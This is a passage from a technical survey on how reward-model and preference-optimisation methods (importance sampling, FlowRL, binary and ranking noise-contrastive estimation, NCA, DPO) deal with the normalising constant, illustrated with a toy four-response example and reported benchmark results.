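evaluated at the sample's position before the move. A sample gains weight if the update lowered its energy, and Z doesn't appear. The weighted average of ∇E then estimates the second term of the gradient. When ESS drops below a threshold, the algorithm redraws the population in proportion to the weights, which removes samples with negligible weight, and makes all the weights equal again.

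The relevant χ² is now between the models at consecutive steps, and it is far smaller than the χ² between p_θ and π_ref. It still limits the learning rate. For Gaussian models, Cuin and colleagues show that ESS falls exponentially with the square of the step size, so they reduce the step size when ESS gets low.

Most of the experiments adjust existing energy-based models towards a given reward, with a KL penalty. On two-dimensional data with a weak penalty, the method achieved better objective values than a rival that keeps an unweighted population, whose samples lag behind the changing model. With a strong penalty, the two were about equal. The method also worked on handwritten digit images and on deblurring photographs.

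None of these tests used text, and their samplers move through a continuous space, whereas sentences are discrete. The convergence proof covers an idealised version with exact averages. Reweighting can't produce new samples, so if no sample is at D, only the Markov chain step can move one there. For language, that step would need a good way of proposing whole new responses.

### Learning a constant for each prompt

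Instead of estimating Z afresh, one can train something to predict it. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, did this while training language models on mathematics and code. They build on generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with probability proportional to a reward. In the notation used here (their β multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of this one), the loss for one response is

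[log Z_φ(x) + log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β]².

If it is zero for every response, then π_θ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z_φ(x). The policy's probabilities sum to one, so Z_φ(x) must equal Z(x) and the policy must be π*.

Before that point, the constant has a different target. For a fixed policy, the value of log Z_φ(x) that minimises the average loss on the policy's own responses is

Σ_y π_θ(y|x) [r(x,y)/β − log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = J(π_θ)/β = log Z(x) − KL(π_θ ‖ π*).

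So the learned constant is too low until the policy reaches the optimum. At the start of training in the toy case with r(D) = 5, it would settle at 0.85, while log Z is 2.29. Dai and Du use the same lower bound to turn maximum likelihood into a game between an energy function and a learned sampler. They warn that if the sampler falls behind the energy function, training improves the bound instead of the likelihood.

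In FlowRL, the network Z_φ has three layers, starts from random weights, and takes as input the average of the language model's internal representations of the prompt. The policies had 7 or 32 billion parameters and produced eight responses per prompt. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues reported that FlowRL improved on GRPO by an average of 10.0% on mathematics benchmarks. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward in its group.

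*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with FlowRL, then tested whether the learned constant was responsible. It replaced log Z_φ(x) with random numbers of mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 36.19% with the random numbers and 35.63% with the network. Individual benchmarks differed more. For example, accuracy with the random numbers was 8 points higher on one and 5 points lower on another. The test therefore doesn't show that noise is better, but it does suggest that the network contributed very little. Training with the network was also unstable in a public log of FlowRL, where the size of the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps, whereas GRPO's gradients stayed small throughout.

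The mathematics makes the first result less surprising than it looks. When responses come from the current policy, the gradient of log π_θ averages to zero, because the probabilities always sum to one. A constant that multiplies this gradient therefore changes its variance but not its average. FlowRL also rescales the rewards in each group to have mean zero and standard deviation one and then multiplies them by 15, so random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 are small by comparison. (FlowRL's other adjustments, such as dividing log-probabilities by length, make the cancellation only approximate.)

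Liu and colleagues drop the network and use the average of r(x,yᵢ)/β − log(π_old(yᵢ|x)/π_ref(yᵢ|x)) over the group, where π_old is the policy that produced the responses. Because this averages logarithms, it estimates the lower bound above, although they describe it as an estimate of log Z. With eight draws from π_ref in the toy case, its mean is 0.85, which is further from 2.29 than the mean of log Ẑ, but its standard deviation is only 0.42. Accepting more bias for less variance is sensible here because the constant is used mainly to reduce variance.

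The full method reached 40.92%, but only 37.02% without a step that clips extreme errors, so most of the gain over FlowRL came from the clipping rather than the new constant. A variant that removed the constant and instead minimised the variance of the same quantity across responses to a prompt barely improved on the untrained model.

The discussion so far assumes that responses are drawn from the policy being trained. On a fixed dataset, the constant matters a great deal because it determines how much probability the policy gives to responses missing from the data. Suppose the data contain only A, B and C, with their true rewards. If Z_φ is 2.442, the loss is zero when D has a probability of 0.008. If Z_φ is 9.84, the loss is zero when the policy scales down the probabilities of A, B and C and gives D the remaining 0.754. When Z_φ is trainable, both solutions fit the data equally well, so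 the constant is now undetermined instead of the reward of D.

Because FlowRL divides log-probabilities by length, its loss is zero when log(π_θ/π_ref) equals the response length times (r/β − log Z_φ). If two responses to the same prompt have the same reward, and that reward is above β log Z_φ, the longer response gets the higher implicit reward. Liu and colleagues consider the approximation mild because responses to reasoning problems tend to have similar lengths. When lengths vary, the order of the implicit rewards may differ from that of the training rewards.

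### The treatments side by side

| Treatment of Z | Formula | What must be sampled | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel it | r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) | At least two responses to the same prompt | The level of rewards for each prompt, and the rewards of responses outside the comparison |
| Estimate it by importance sampling | Ẑ = (1/n) Σ exp(r(x,yᵢ)/β) | Responses from π_ref | Low-energy responses that π_ref rarely produces |
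| Learn it as a parameter | log p = log π_ref − E − c(x) | Observed responses, and noise with known probabilities | A reliable c(x) when each prompt has few responses |
| Learn it as a network in x | [log Z_φ(x) + log(π_θ/π_ref) − r/β]² | Responses from the policy | The true Z, until the policy reaches π* |
| Sample from the model | ∇E(x,y) − Σ p_θ ∇E | Observed responses, and new ones from p_θ after each update | The value of Z, and regions the sampler never visits |
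| Differentiate it away | ∇_y log p = ∇_y log π_ref − ∇_y E | Observed data only, in a continuous space | In practice, the relative weight of well-separated regions |
| Normalise by construction | r = β log(π_θ/π_ref) | Nothing beyond the training pairs | β log Z(x), the level of rewards for each prompt |

Binary noise-contrastive estimation handles the normalising constant Z with a learned parameter c(x). Score matching uses the derivative of the log-density with respect to y, so Z drops out because it doesn't depend on y.

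DPO takes the last route, which solves the computational problem but does not determine D's reward. Comparisons among A, B and C fix only the ratios of their probabilities, so the DPO loss is the same whether a policy with those ratios gives D a probability of 0.008 or 0.754. In the second policy, D has an implicit reward of 2.71 and C has −0.29, so D, the worst response, ranks first. Only a loss that includes D, for instance as a negative drawn from π_ref, can distinguish the two policies.

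## Binary noise-contrastive estimation

Binary noise-contrastive estimation puts D into the loss by drawing negatives from a known distribution. In *Noise-contrastive estimation*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) proposed fitting an unnormalised model by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial samples, called noise. For a reward model, the noise can be fluent text from the reference policy.

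### From a classifier to a density

For one prompt, the method works as follows.

1. Collect observed responses from the data distribution p_d.
2. Draw ν responses from the noise distribution p_n for each observed one.
3. Mix them, and train a classifier to predict which source each response came from, using log p_θ(y|x) − log p_n(y|x) − log ν as its logit.

Here log p_θ(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) − E_θ(x,y) − c(x), where c(x) is a free parameter standing in for log Z(x). If the noise is π_ref and ν = 1, π_ref cancels and the logit is s(x,y) = r_θ(x,y) − c(x). The classifier is then simply the reward network with an adjustable offset, and the loss is

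L = −½ Σ_y p_d(y|x) log σ(s(x,y)) − ½ Σ_y p_n(y|x) log σ(−s(x,y)).

To find the optimum, differentiate with respect to the logit of a single response:

Binary noise-contrastive estimation trains a classifier with logit s(x, y) to distinguish responses sampled from the data distribution p_d(y|x) from responses sampled equally often from a noise distribution p_n(y|x). For each pair (x, y), setting the derivative of the expected logistic loss with respect to s to zero gives −½ p_d(y|x) [1 − σ(s)] + ½ p_n(y|x) σ(s) = 0, where σ is the logistic sigmoid, so σ(s) = p_d / (p_d + p_n) and s = log(p_d / p_n).

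A response that is three times as common in the data as in the noise therefore gets a logit of log 3. Since p_n is known, the logit also determines p_d.

In the toy case, take π* as the data distribution and π_ref as the noise.

| Response | Noise π_ref | Data π* | Probability of being data | Optimal logit | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.205 | 0.291 | −0.89 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.334 | 0.527 | 0.11 | 1 |
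| C | 0.15 | 0.454 | 0.752 | 1.11 | 2 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.131 | −1.89 | −1 |

Each logit is r − log Z, so the classifier recovers the logits' absolute level as well as their order and the gaps between them. Adding 0.89 to all four logits would leave every pairwise loss unchanged, but it would raise L from 0.612 to 0.695, slightly worse than the 0.693 of a classifier that gives every example a probability of 1/2. L also differs between the two policies that the DPO loss could not distinguish. With their implicit rewards as logits, L is 0.612 for the policy that gives D a probability of 0.008 and 0.864 for the one that gives it 0.754.

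Maximum likelihood can't treat the constant as a free parameter, for the same reason that it can't drop Z. Noise-contrastive estimation can, because lowering c(x) makes noise samples look more like data to the classifier, and the second term of the loss penalises that. *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) proves that the best unconstrained solution sums to one. It also proves that the estimator is consistent if the model is correct, the noise distribution can produce every sample the data distribution can, and some technical conditions hold.

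These results are for a single distribution, whereas a reward model has a different Z(x) for every prompt. The network must therefore be flexible enough to get the offset right on each prompt. The ranking form of the method does not require this.

Fixing the level this way doesn't make rewards comparable across prompts. The logit compares a response with what π_ref usually produces for the same prompt, so if π_ref already answers a prompt well, a good answer gets a low logit. *Poolwise* found that subtracting each prompt's average reward, which is a similar adjustment, made training data selection worse.

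### How close the noise should be

The variance of the estimate depends on the noise. Gutmann and Hyvärinen showed that, for a normalised model whose noise matches the data exactly, the variance with plenty of data is 1 + 1/ν times that of maximum likelihood, where ν is the number of noise samples per observation. The variance is therefore twice that of maximum likelihood when ν is 1, and 1.1 times when ν is 10. The choice of noise matters less as ν grows. They recommend noise that is easy to sample, has a computable probability and resembles the data, with as many noise samples as the computer can handle.

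The noise should resemble the data because a classifier learns little from an easy task. Suppose each noise sample consisted of 40 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Each token would have a log-probability of −10.8 under the noise distribution, while tokens in human text average perhaps −3 under a good language model. The KL divergence from data to noise would therefore be around 300 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The classifier could separate the two almost perfectly by checking whether the text is English, so its loss would be close to zero before it had learned which English responses are better.

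Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, named this the density-chasm problem and found that it typically appeared once the divergence exceeded about 20 nats. In one test, they estimated the ratio between a very narrow and a broad Gaussian. The model had the correct form and one parameter, fitted by grid search, so neither a wrong model nor a poor optimiser could explain a failure. The estimate from 10,000 samples was still far off, and the error shrank only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

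Even unlimited data would not solve the problem. Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, studied two Gaussians with unit variance and means R apart, using exact averages instead of samples. The loss starts at log 2 when the model equals the noise, and its minimum is roughly exp(−R²/8). For R = 10, a divergence of 50 nats, the minimum is a few millionths. Near the solution, a parameter error of 0.5 raises the loss by only about 0.00001. With standard step sizes, the number of steps that gradient descent and Newton's method need grows exponentially in R².

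One remedy is to divide the gradient by its length. Liu and colleagues prove that this reduces the number of steps for the Gaussian problem to a polynomial in R, because the gradient and the curvature shrink by the same exponential factor. For a broader class of distributions, they also replace the logistic loss with an exponential one, which they call eNCE. Normalised gradients beat ordinary gradient descent on Gaussians in one and sixteen dimensions and on images of handwritten digits, though the comparison on images covered only how fast the loss fell. eNCE would be most useful when data and noise are far apart, but it can be numerically unstable in that case.

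Rhodes and colleagues instead divide the gap into smaller ones. They build a chain of datasets p₀, p₁, …, p_m that leads from the data to the noise, train a classifier between each pair of neighbours, and multiply the ratios:

p₀/p_m = (p₀/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × … × (p_{m−1}/p_m).

In the narrow-Gaussian test, the chain was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier with 100,000. On handwritten digits, a Gaussian noise distribution alone needed 2.01 bits per pixel to describe an image. Ordinary noise-contrastive estimation reduced this only to 1.99, by a conservative estimate, and the chain reduced it to 1.35. When the noise distribution was a neural density model that already reached 1.12, the two methods performed almost equally, at 1.10 and 1.09.

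For images, the intermediate data are weighted blends of a real image and a noise sample. For discrete data, Rhodes and colleagues splice part of one sample onto part of the other, and they consider language a promising application. But splicing two responses usually produces text that neither distribution would generate, so a classifier might learn to detect the splice instead of quality. Other methods keep updating the noise so that it stays hard to distinguish from the data. Liu and colleagues include generative adversarial networks among these methods.

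### Language models as noise

A pretrained language model meets most of these requirements, since it is easy to sample from, its probabilities are computable and its text resembles human writing. Deng and colleagues used one as both the base distribution of their residual model and the noise, so the logit reduced to −E. Training lowered the energy of human text and raised the energy of the model's own continuations. The energy network could process a whole passage in both directions, which an ordinary language model can't do while generating.

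Deng and colleagues tested the method on half a billion words of fiction and 16 billion words of news. Each example was a 120-token prompt followed by 40 more tokens, and the language model generated 128 alternative continuations per prompt for the fiction and 16 for the news. The baselines included language models with as many parameters as the base model and energy network combined. The residual models had lower estimated perplexity on both datasets, and human evaluators preferred their text. In theory, the trained model should not need a normalising constant Z, but Deng and colleagues estimated it anyway because training is not guaranteed to reach the optimum.

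The energy here measures how much more likely a human is to write a passage than the language model is, so it rewards text for sounding human rather than for being helpful. It is also reliable only on text that humans or the language model might produce. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work by Bakhtin and others in which such a classifier was not robust to random perturbations of the text. This is expected, because scrambled text is rare in both the data and the noise, so the loss hardly constrains the classifier's logit on it.

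Longer responses are harder because the divergence between the data and the language model adds up over tokens. At 0.1 nats per token, it would be 4 nats for 40 tokens but 20 nats for 200, the level at which Rhodes and colleagues saw estimates fail. *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation* (2024) applies the same loss to a model that generates text by gradually restoring corrupted text. The real text and the negatives are then both restorations of the same corrupted passage, which keeps them closer together.

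### Using ratings to stand in for data from π*

The toy example assumed samples from π*, which nobody has before training. Developers often have a set of rated responses instead. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He et al., 2024) uses these in place of samples from π* by giving them importance weights proportional to exp(r/α), where α is the temperature written as β in the formula for π*.

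For K responses with ratings r₁, …, r_K, let

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α) and r̂ᵢ = β log( π_θ(yᵢ|x) / π_ref(yᵢ|x) ),

so that r̂ᵢ is the implicit reward. Their NCA loss is

L_NCA = −Σᵢ [ wᵢ log σ(r̂ᵢ) + (1/K) log σ(−r̂ᵢ) ].

Every response serves both as data, with weight wᵢ, and as noise, with weight 1/K. If each implicit reward could vary freely, the optimum for a single list would be

r̂ᵢ = log(K wᵢ) = rᵢ/α − log[ (1/K) Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α) ].

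The last term estimates log Z from the list. If A, B, C and D each appear once and α = 1, the optimal values are −1.05, −0.05, 0.95 and −2.05. The gaps are correct, but the level is 0.16 too low because the list doesn't follow π_ref. The same thing happens when the responses come from other language models, as they did in the experiments with ratings. With ratings, a mismatched source of responses therefore shifts the level but doesn't change the order.

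The softmax variant, InfoNCA, asks which of K responses came from π* if the other K − 1 came from π_ref. By Bayes' rule, the answer is response i with probability wᵢ. The loss compares these probabilities with the policy's own:

L_InfoNCA = −Σᵢ wᵢ log[ exp(r̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(r̂ⱼ) ].

The InfoNCA loss depends only on differences between implicit rewards, so its optimum is r/α plus any constant for the prompt. As α approaches zero, all the weight goes to the response with the highest rating, and with K = 2 the loss becomes −log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l), which is the DPO loss. The two methods justify this loss differently. In this limit, InfoNCA's ideal policy always gives the top-rated response, whereas DPO can learn finite gaps between implicit rewards when annotators disagree.

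### Why the preferred response should not lose probability

During DPO training, the probability of the preferred response often falls along with that of the rejected one. The loss permits this as long as the gap between them widens. Chen and colleagues argue that NCA prevents it by fixing the level. For a chosen and a rejected response, their loss becomes

−log σ(r̂_w) − ½ log σ(−r̂_w) − ½ log σ(−r̂_l).

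The first two terms are lowest at r̂_w = log 2 = 0.69, while the last pushes r̂_l down. A pair with implicit rewards of 0.69 for the chosen response and −4.31 for the rejected one has the same gap, 5, as a pair with −1 and −6, so the DPO loss is 0.007 for both. The NCA loss is 0.96 for the first pair and 1.47 for the second. In the second pair, NCA pushes the chosen response's implicit reward up with a gradient of magnitude 0.60, about 90 times that of DPO. With β = 0.1, an implicit reward of log 2 means that the policy gives the response about a thousand times its probability under π_ref.

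For lists, the guarantee covers only the best response, because only its exp(r/α) is certain to be at least the list's average. In the toy list, B has the second-highest rating, but its optimal implicit reward is slightly negative.

The pairwise version also does not recover the Bradley–Terry reward gaps. If annotators compare independent draws from π_ref, the optimal implicit reward is log 2w(y), where w(y) is again the response's average chance of beating such a draw. The gaps are therefore as compressed as those the full likelihood recovers from winning responses, and no response's implicit reward can exceed log 2.

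The proof that NCA recovers π* takes r̂ = log(π_θ/π_ref), which assumes β = 1, but the main experiments used β = 0.01 and 0.1. At the NCA optimum, Σ π_ref exp(r̂) must equal 1. When r̂ = β log(π_θ/π_ref), Σ π_ref exp(r̂/β) must also equal 1, because a policy's probabilities sum to 1. Unless r̂ is zero everywhere, both can hold only when β = 1. In the toy case with β = 0.1, C's implicit reward can't exceed 0.1 × log(1/0.15) = 0.19, but its target is 1.11. The loss may still behave well on long responses, because their very low probability under π_ref makes this ceiling much higher, but the proof doesn't cover values of β other than 1.

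### Results with ratings and with pairs

Chen and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 instructions with four responses each, rated from 0 to 10 by GPT-4. GPT-4 also judged the trained models on the benchmarks MT-bench and AlpacaEval, and people compared the models' answers with those of the DPO model.

| Training | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Human win rate against DPO |
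|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond supervised fine-tuning | 6.45 | 85.20 | – |
| DPO, one pair per prompt | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best response against each of the others | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

InfoNCA did best on both automatic benchmarks. NCA did best in the human evaluation, but the differences there were small. MT-bench has 80 questions with two turns each, so if people judged every turn once, NCA beat DPO with three pairs by only two judgements, and DPO with three pairs beat InfoNCA by another two.

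Using more responses per prompt generally improved performance. With MT-bench rescaled to 100 points, the average over both methods and both benchmarks rose from 81.9 with two responses to 82.4 with three and 83.5 with four. The ratings themselves may have contributed much less. The default α was 0.01, so if the losses use GPT-4's scale directly, a response rated a tenth of a point higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight. Training would then depend almost entirely on which response is rated best. In a grid search, performance was also less sensitive to α than to β.

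Dividing by the reference policy was essential. When Chen and colleagues omitted this division and defined the implicit reward as β log π_θ, NCA's MT-bench score fell from 7.52 to 5.82, below that of the model before this training. This fits the derivation, in which the logit must be the log-ratio of the model to the noise distribution.

The other main experiment used UltraInteract, a set of chosen and rejected solutions to reasoning problems. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics rose from 24.5 to 25.5 with DPO and to 35.7 with NCA. Most of NCA's lead came from two sets of arithmetic word problems, SVAMP and ASDiv. On the other six tests, the model averaged 22.3 before training, 20.7 with DPO and 24.3 with NCA. A larger model, Mixtral-8×7B, started at 56.3 and rose to 57.9 with NCA but fell to 50.1 with DPO, so most of the gap between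 the two methods came from DPO making the model worse.

The probability of the preferred responses rose under NCA and fell under DPO, as the theory predicts. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that this difference explains NCA's better reasoning results, because the preferred response to a mathematics problem is often the correct answer. The comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model used β = 0.1 for both methods, and their grid search on UltraFeedback found DPO more sensitive to such settings, so better tuning might narrow the gap. They suggest NCA for mathematics and coding, and think DPO may suit tasks such as summarisation, where a preferred response is merely better than the alternative.

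NCA is now available in TRL, a widely used training library, and *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* includes it as a baseline. Chen and colleagues evaluated the text that the policies generated and the probabilities of training responses, but not how the implicit rewards rank new responses.

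## Ranking noise-contrastive estimation

The binary form needs a correct offset c(x) for every prompt. Ranking noise-contrastive estimation trains the classifier to pick the observed response from a list of responses to one prompt. Terms shared by the whole list cancel, which removes the offset. The name is slightly misleading, because the method learns to put the observed response first but not to order the negatives, as *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2025) points out.

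### Picking one response out of a list

For one prompt, draw an observed response y₀ from the data distribution p_d and M negatives y₁, …, y_M from a noise distribution p_n, then shuffle them. If the data followed the model, the probability of the list with the observed response in position i would be p_θ(yᵢ|x) times the noise probabilities of all the others. Each position is equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives

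P(i | list) = [p_θ(yᵢ|x)/p_n(yᵢ|x)] / Σ_k [p_θ(y_k|x)/p_n(y_k|x)].

As Dai and Du note, Z_θ(x) divides every term and cancels, so there is no constant to learn. Substituting the energy-based model leaves a softmax with logits

s(x,y) = r_θ(x,y) + log π_ref(y|x) − log p_n(y|x),

and the loss is

L = −log [ exp(s(x,y₀)) / Σ_{k=0}^{M} exp(s(x,y_k)) ].

If the negatives come from π_ref, the last two terms of the logit cancel, leaving only the reward. Otherwise the correction is essential. In the toy case, let π* be the data distribution, and suppose another language model supplies negatives A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.65 and 0.05. Training without the correction would fit rewards of log(π*/p_n), which are 0.72, 0.51, −0.36 and −1.89. C, the best response, would rank third because it is sampled so often as a negative.

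With negatives from π_ref and M = 1, the true rewards 0, 1, 2 and −1 give an average loss of 0.543, and adding 5 to all four leaves the loss unchanged. Raising only r(D) to 5 gives a loss of 0.711, which is worse than the 0.693 from giving every response the same reward. Minimizing the loss therefore corrects the mistake about D but leaves one additive constant per prompt undetermined, whereas the binary form fixes the level at r − log Z. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) proves that two reward functions make the same predictions on every possible list exactly when they differ by such a constant, c(x).

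For M = 1 and noise from π_ref, the loss is −log σ(r(x,y₀) − r(x,y₁)), which is the pairwise logistic loss applied to different data. In a comparison, an annotator picks one of two responses, and the loss recovers the Bradley–Terry rewards wherever the two came from. The same holds for a longer list if the annotator picks each response with probability proportional to exp(r). In noise-contrastive estimation, y₀ is drawn from p_d independently of the negatives. If a developer pairs the winner of each comparison with a fresh draw from π_ref instead of the response it beat, the formula stays the same, but the loss recovers the same compressed reward gaps as the full likelihood fitted to winning responses.

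### From one negative to the full likelihood

The gradient for one list is

∇L = ∇E(x,y₀) − Σ_{k=0}^{M} w_k ∇E(x,y_k),

where w_k is the softmax probability of response k. This has the form of the full likelihood gradient, with a weighted list in place of all possible responses. With noise from π_ref, the average of exp(r) over the list approaches Z(x) as M grows, so L − log(M+1) approaches −r(x,y₀) + log Z(x). That is the negative log-likelihood of y₀, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the parameters.

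The denominator also includes the observed response, y₀. Plain importance sampling would estimate Z from the negatives only. With one negative, the estimate of log Z is r(x,y₁) and the loss is r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀), which has no minimum because widening the gap always lowers it. Including y₀ turns this into the logistic loss, which has a minimum. *On the connection between Noise-Contrastive Estimation and Contrastive Divergence* (Olmin, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2024) shows that the ranking form is maximum likelihood with conditional importance sampling, in which one member of the sample is given in advance. If that member comes from the model's own distribution, the estimate of ∇log Z is unbiased for any M. In training it comes from the data, so the bias shrinks as the model approaches the data distribution, unlike the bias of plain importance sampling.

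A short list can therefore lead to the right answer, but it may do so slowly. In the toy case with r(D) wrongly set to 5, a full likelihood step of size η lowers r(D) by 0.746η on average over observed responses, while a ranking step with one negative lowers it by 0.048η. D is the negative in only 5% of such lists, but it is among the negatives in 30% of lists with M = 7 and 80% with M = 31.

### What Ma and Collins proved

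Ma and Collins compared the two forms for conditional models, where each input x has its own Z(x). Both proofs require that some parameter setting gives the true conditional distribution and that the noise can produce every response. The ranking form is then consistent for any fixed M ≥ 1. The binary form is consistent for any fixed M only if log Z(x) is also the same for every input or the network is flexible enough to absorb it. This condition is demanding because it imposes one constraint per input on a limited number of parameters.

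Their counterexample has two prompts with two responses each. The unnormalised probabilities exp(r) are θ₁ and θ₂ for the first prompt, and θ₂ for both responses to the second. The true values are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 3, so the normalising constants are 4 and 6. With uniform noise, the binary classifier has to match exp(r) to the normalised probabilities, which are 1/4 and 3/4 for the first prompt and 1/2 and 1/2 for the second. The estimate of θ₁ is therefore 1/4. θ₂ appears in the other three cases, so its estimate is their average, 7/12. This makes the estimated odds for the first prompt 3 to 7 instead of 1 to 3, and adding data or negatives does not correct them. The ranking form compares responses only within a prompt, so it recovers the correct odds for both prompts.

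The binary form can be corrected with a separate constant for each input, but these constants have to be estimated. In simulations with 16,000 observations, 100 possible labels and 32 negatives, Ma and Collins raised the number of distinct inputs from 100 to 400. The binary form's error grew as it had more constants to estimate, while the ranking form's error didn't depend on the number of inputs. Without the constants, the binary form did even worse, and the KL divergence from the true distribution to its estimate was 0.19 with 100 inputs and 0.26 with 400.

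Real networks may be flexible enough for the binary form. Ma and Collins trained next-word predictors of three sizes on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, drawing negatives according to overall word frequency. The table gives test perplexity (lower is better) with 1,600 negatives. The regularised versions add a penalty that keeps Z(x) close to 1.

| Training | Small | Medium | Large |
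|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 111.5 | 82.7 | 78.4 |
| Ranking | 110.6 | 81.7 | 77.5 |
| Binary | 104.8 | 81.5 | 75.9 |
| Maximum likelihood, regularised | 105.4 | 79.9 | 77.0 |
| Ranking, regularised | 105.4 | 79.8 | 75.0 |
| Binary, regularised | 104.8 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

Without the penalty, the binary form performed better at every network size, which suggests that these networks could roughly absorb log Z(x) and that training them to do so helped. With the penalty, the ranking form performed better for the medium and large networks. The ranking form is consistent under weaker assumptions, which is a reason to prefer it for a reward model but doesn't guarantee a better result on finite data.

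Both forms approach the efficiency of maximum likelihood as M grows. Under further smoothness and boundedness conditions, and for M above some threshold, Ma and Collins bound the gap in asymptotic mean squared error by C/√M for the ranking form and C/M for the binary form. These are upper bounds with unspecified constants, so they don't show that the ranking form is less efficient. When the noise matches the data, every response in the list has weight 1/(M+1), and the variance is 1 + 1/M times that of maximum likelihood. Gutmann and Hyvärinen found the same factor for the binary form with a normalised model.

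### The log(M+1) limit

Researchers also use this loss, under the name InfoNCE, to estimate mutual information, which measures how much knowing the prompt tells you about the response. The negatives are then responses drawn independently of the prompt. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) derives the estimate log(M+1) − L as a lower bound on the true mutual information. Since L can't be negative, the estimate can't exceed log(M+1) with any network. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that if the true mutual information is larger than this limit, a powerful network's estimate will come close to the limit after a few epochs and stay there.

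When the negatives come from π_ref, log(M+1) − L is a lower bound on the KL divergence from the data to π_ref, which is 0.341 nats in the toy case. With one negative, this estimate is 0.150 at the optimum and cannot exceed log 2 = 0.693. As M grows, the estimate at the optimum rises to 0.341. In the limit of large M, the estimate becomes the average reward of the data minus log Z, which *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) identifies as the Donsker–Varadhan lower bound on the divergence.

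The learned rewards can differ by more than log(M+1). *Clustering by Maximizing Mutual Information Across Views* (2021) shows that the log of the density ratio plus a constant maximises the bound, and nothing limits the range of this function. In the toy case, the optimal rewards are 0, 1, 2 and −1 for every M, so C and D differ by 3 even when M = 1 and log(M+1) is only 0.69.

The limit does mean that a short list reveals little about large gaps. If the observed response leads all 127 negatives by 10 units, the loss is already below 0.006. Extending the lead to 15 units barely lowers it, so training will get the order right long before it gets the size of the gap right. For log(M+1) to reach the 20 nats of divergence estimated earlier for 200-token responses, a list would need nearly 500 million entries. This is the density-chasm problem again. Consistency guarantees the correct result only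 with unlimited data, and the amount needed here may be impractical to collect.

### Good responses among the negatives

Some negatives will be as good as the observed response or better. When the noise distribution is known, these false negatives do no harm on average, and the method depends on them. With one negative from π_ref, C is the observed response and A the negative in 22.7% of toy-case lists, and the reverse is true in 3.1%. The ratio is e² = 7.39, which is why the loss gives a reward gap of 2 between them. If a developer removed C from the negatives because it is a good response, C would appear only as the observed response, and no finite reward for it would minimize the loss.

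The problem arises when negatives come from a source whose probabilities don't enter the loss, as in the example where C ranked third. Developers often do this on purpose by choosing "hard" negatives, the wrong answers that get the highest rewards from the current model. *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation* (Zhang and Stratos, 2021) treats the uncorrected loss as a biased estimate of the likelihood gradient, and states that the bias vanishes if the negatives are independent draws from the model and the model already matches the data.

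The uncorrected softmax generally gives a biased gradient. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the model is exactly right, and each list has one negative drawn from the model. Both entries are the first response in 49% of lists, and the list has one of each in 42%. The uncorrected softmax gives the first response a weight of 0.7 in the mixed lists, so its average weight is 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.7 = 0.784, instead of the 0.7 needed for an unbiased gradient. Training would therefore lower the reward of the better response even though the model was already correct. The bias nearly disappears when a single response has almost all the probability. This is roughly the case in entity linking, the task Zhang and Stratos studied, where a name in a text has one correct entry in a knowledge base. Most prompts to a language model have many good responses, so the correction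 matters more for reward models.

### The energy-based preference model of Hong and colleagues

In *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turn a list loss of this kind into a replacement for DPO. They do this because the pairwise fit may have many minimisers, only one of which is the optimal policy π*. If a response never appears in a comparison, the fit does not constrain its implicit reward, as with the two policies that gave D probabilities of 0.008 and 0.754. They saw a symptom of this after DPO training, when responses copied from unrelated prompts had implicit rewards not much below those of the rejected responses, although nobody would prefer an answer to a different question.

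Their alternative, the infinite preference model, concerns the probability that people prefer a response to every other possible text, and takes it to be

p(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)) / Σ_y′ exp(r(x,y′)).

The fitted version replaces r with the policy's implicit reward r̂. The theorem states that the maximum likelihood estimate exists, is unique, and satisfies r̂(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x), so the fitted policy is π*. It assumes that people could prefer only finitely many responses, that these have finite rewards, and that all other text has a reward of minus infinity. The proof uses the fact that cross-entropy is lowest only when the fitted distribution equals the true one, so the two rewards differ only by a constant for each prompt. That constant is determined because the policy's probabilities sum to one.

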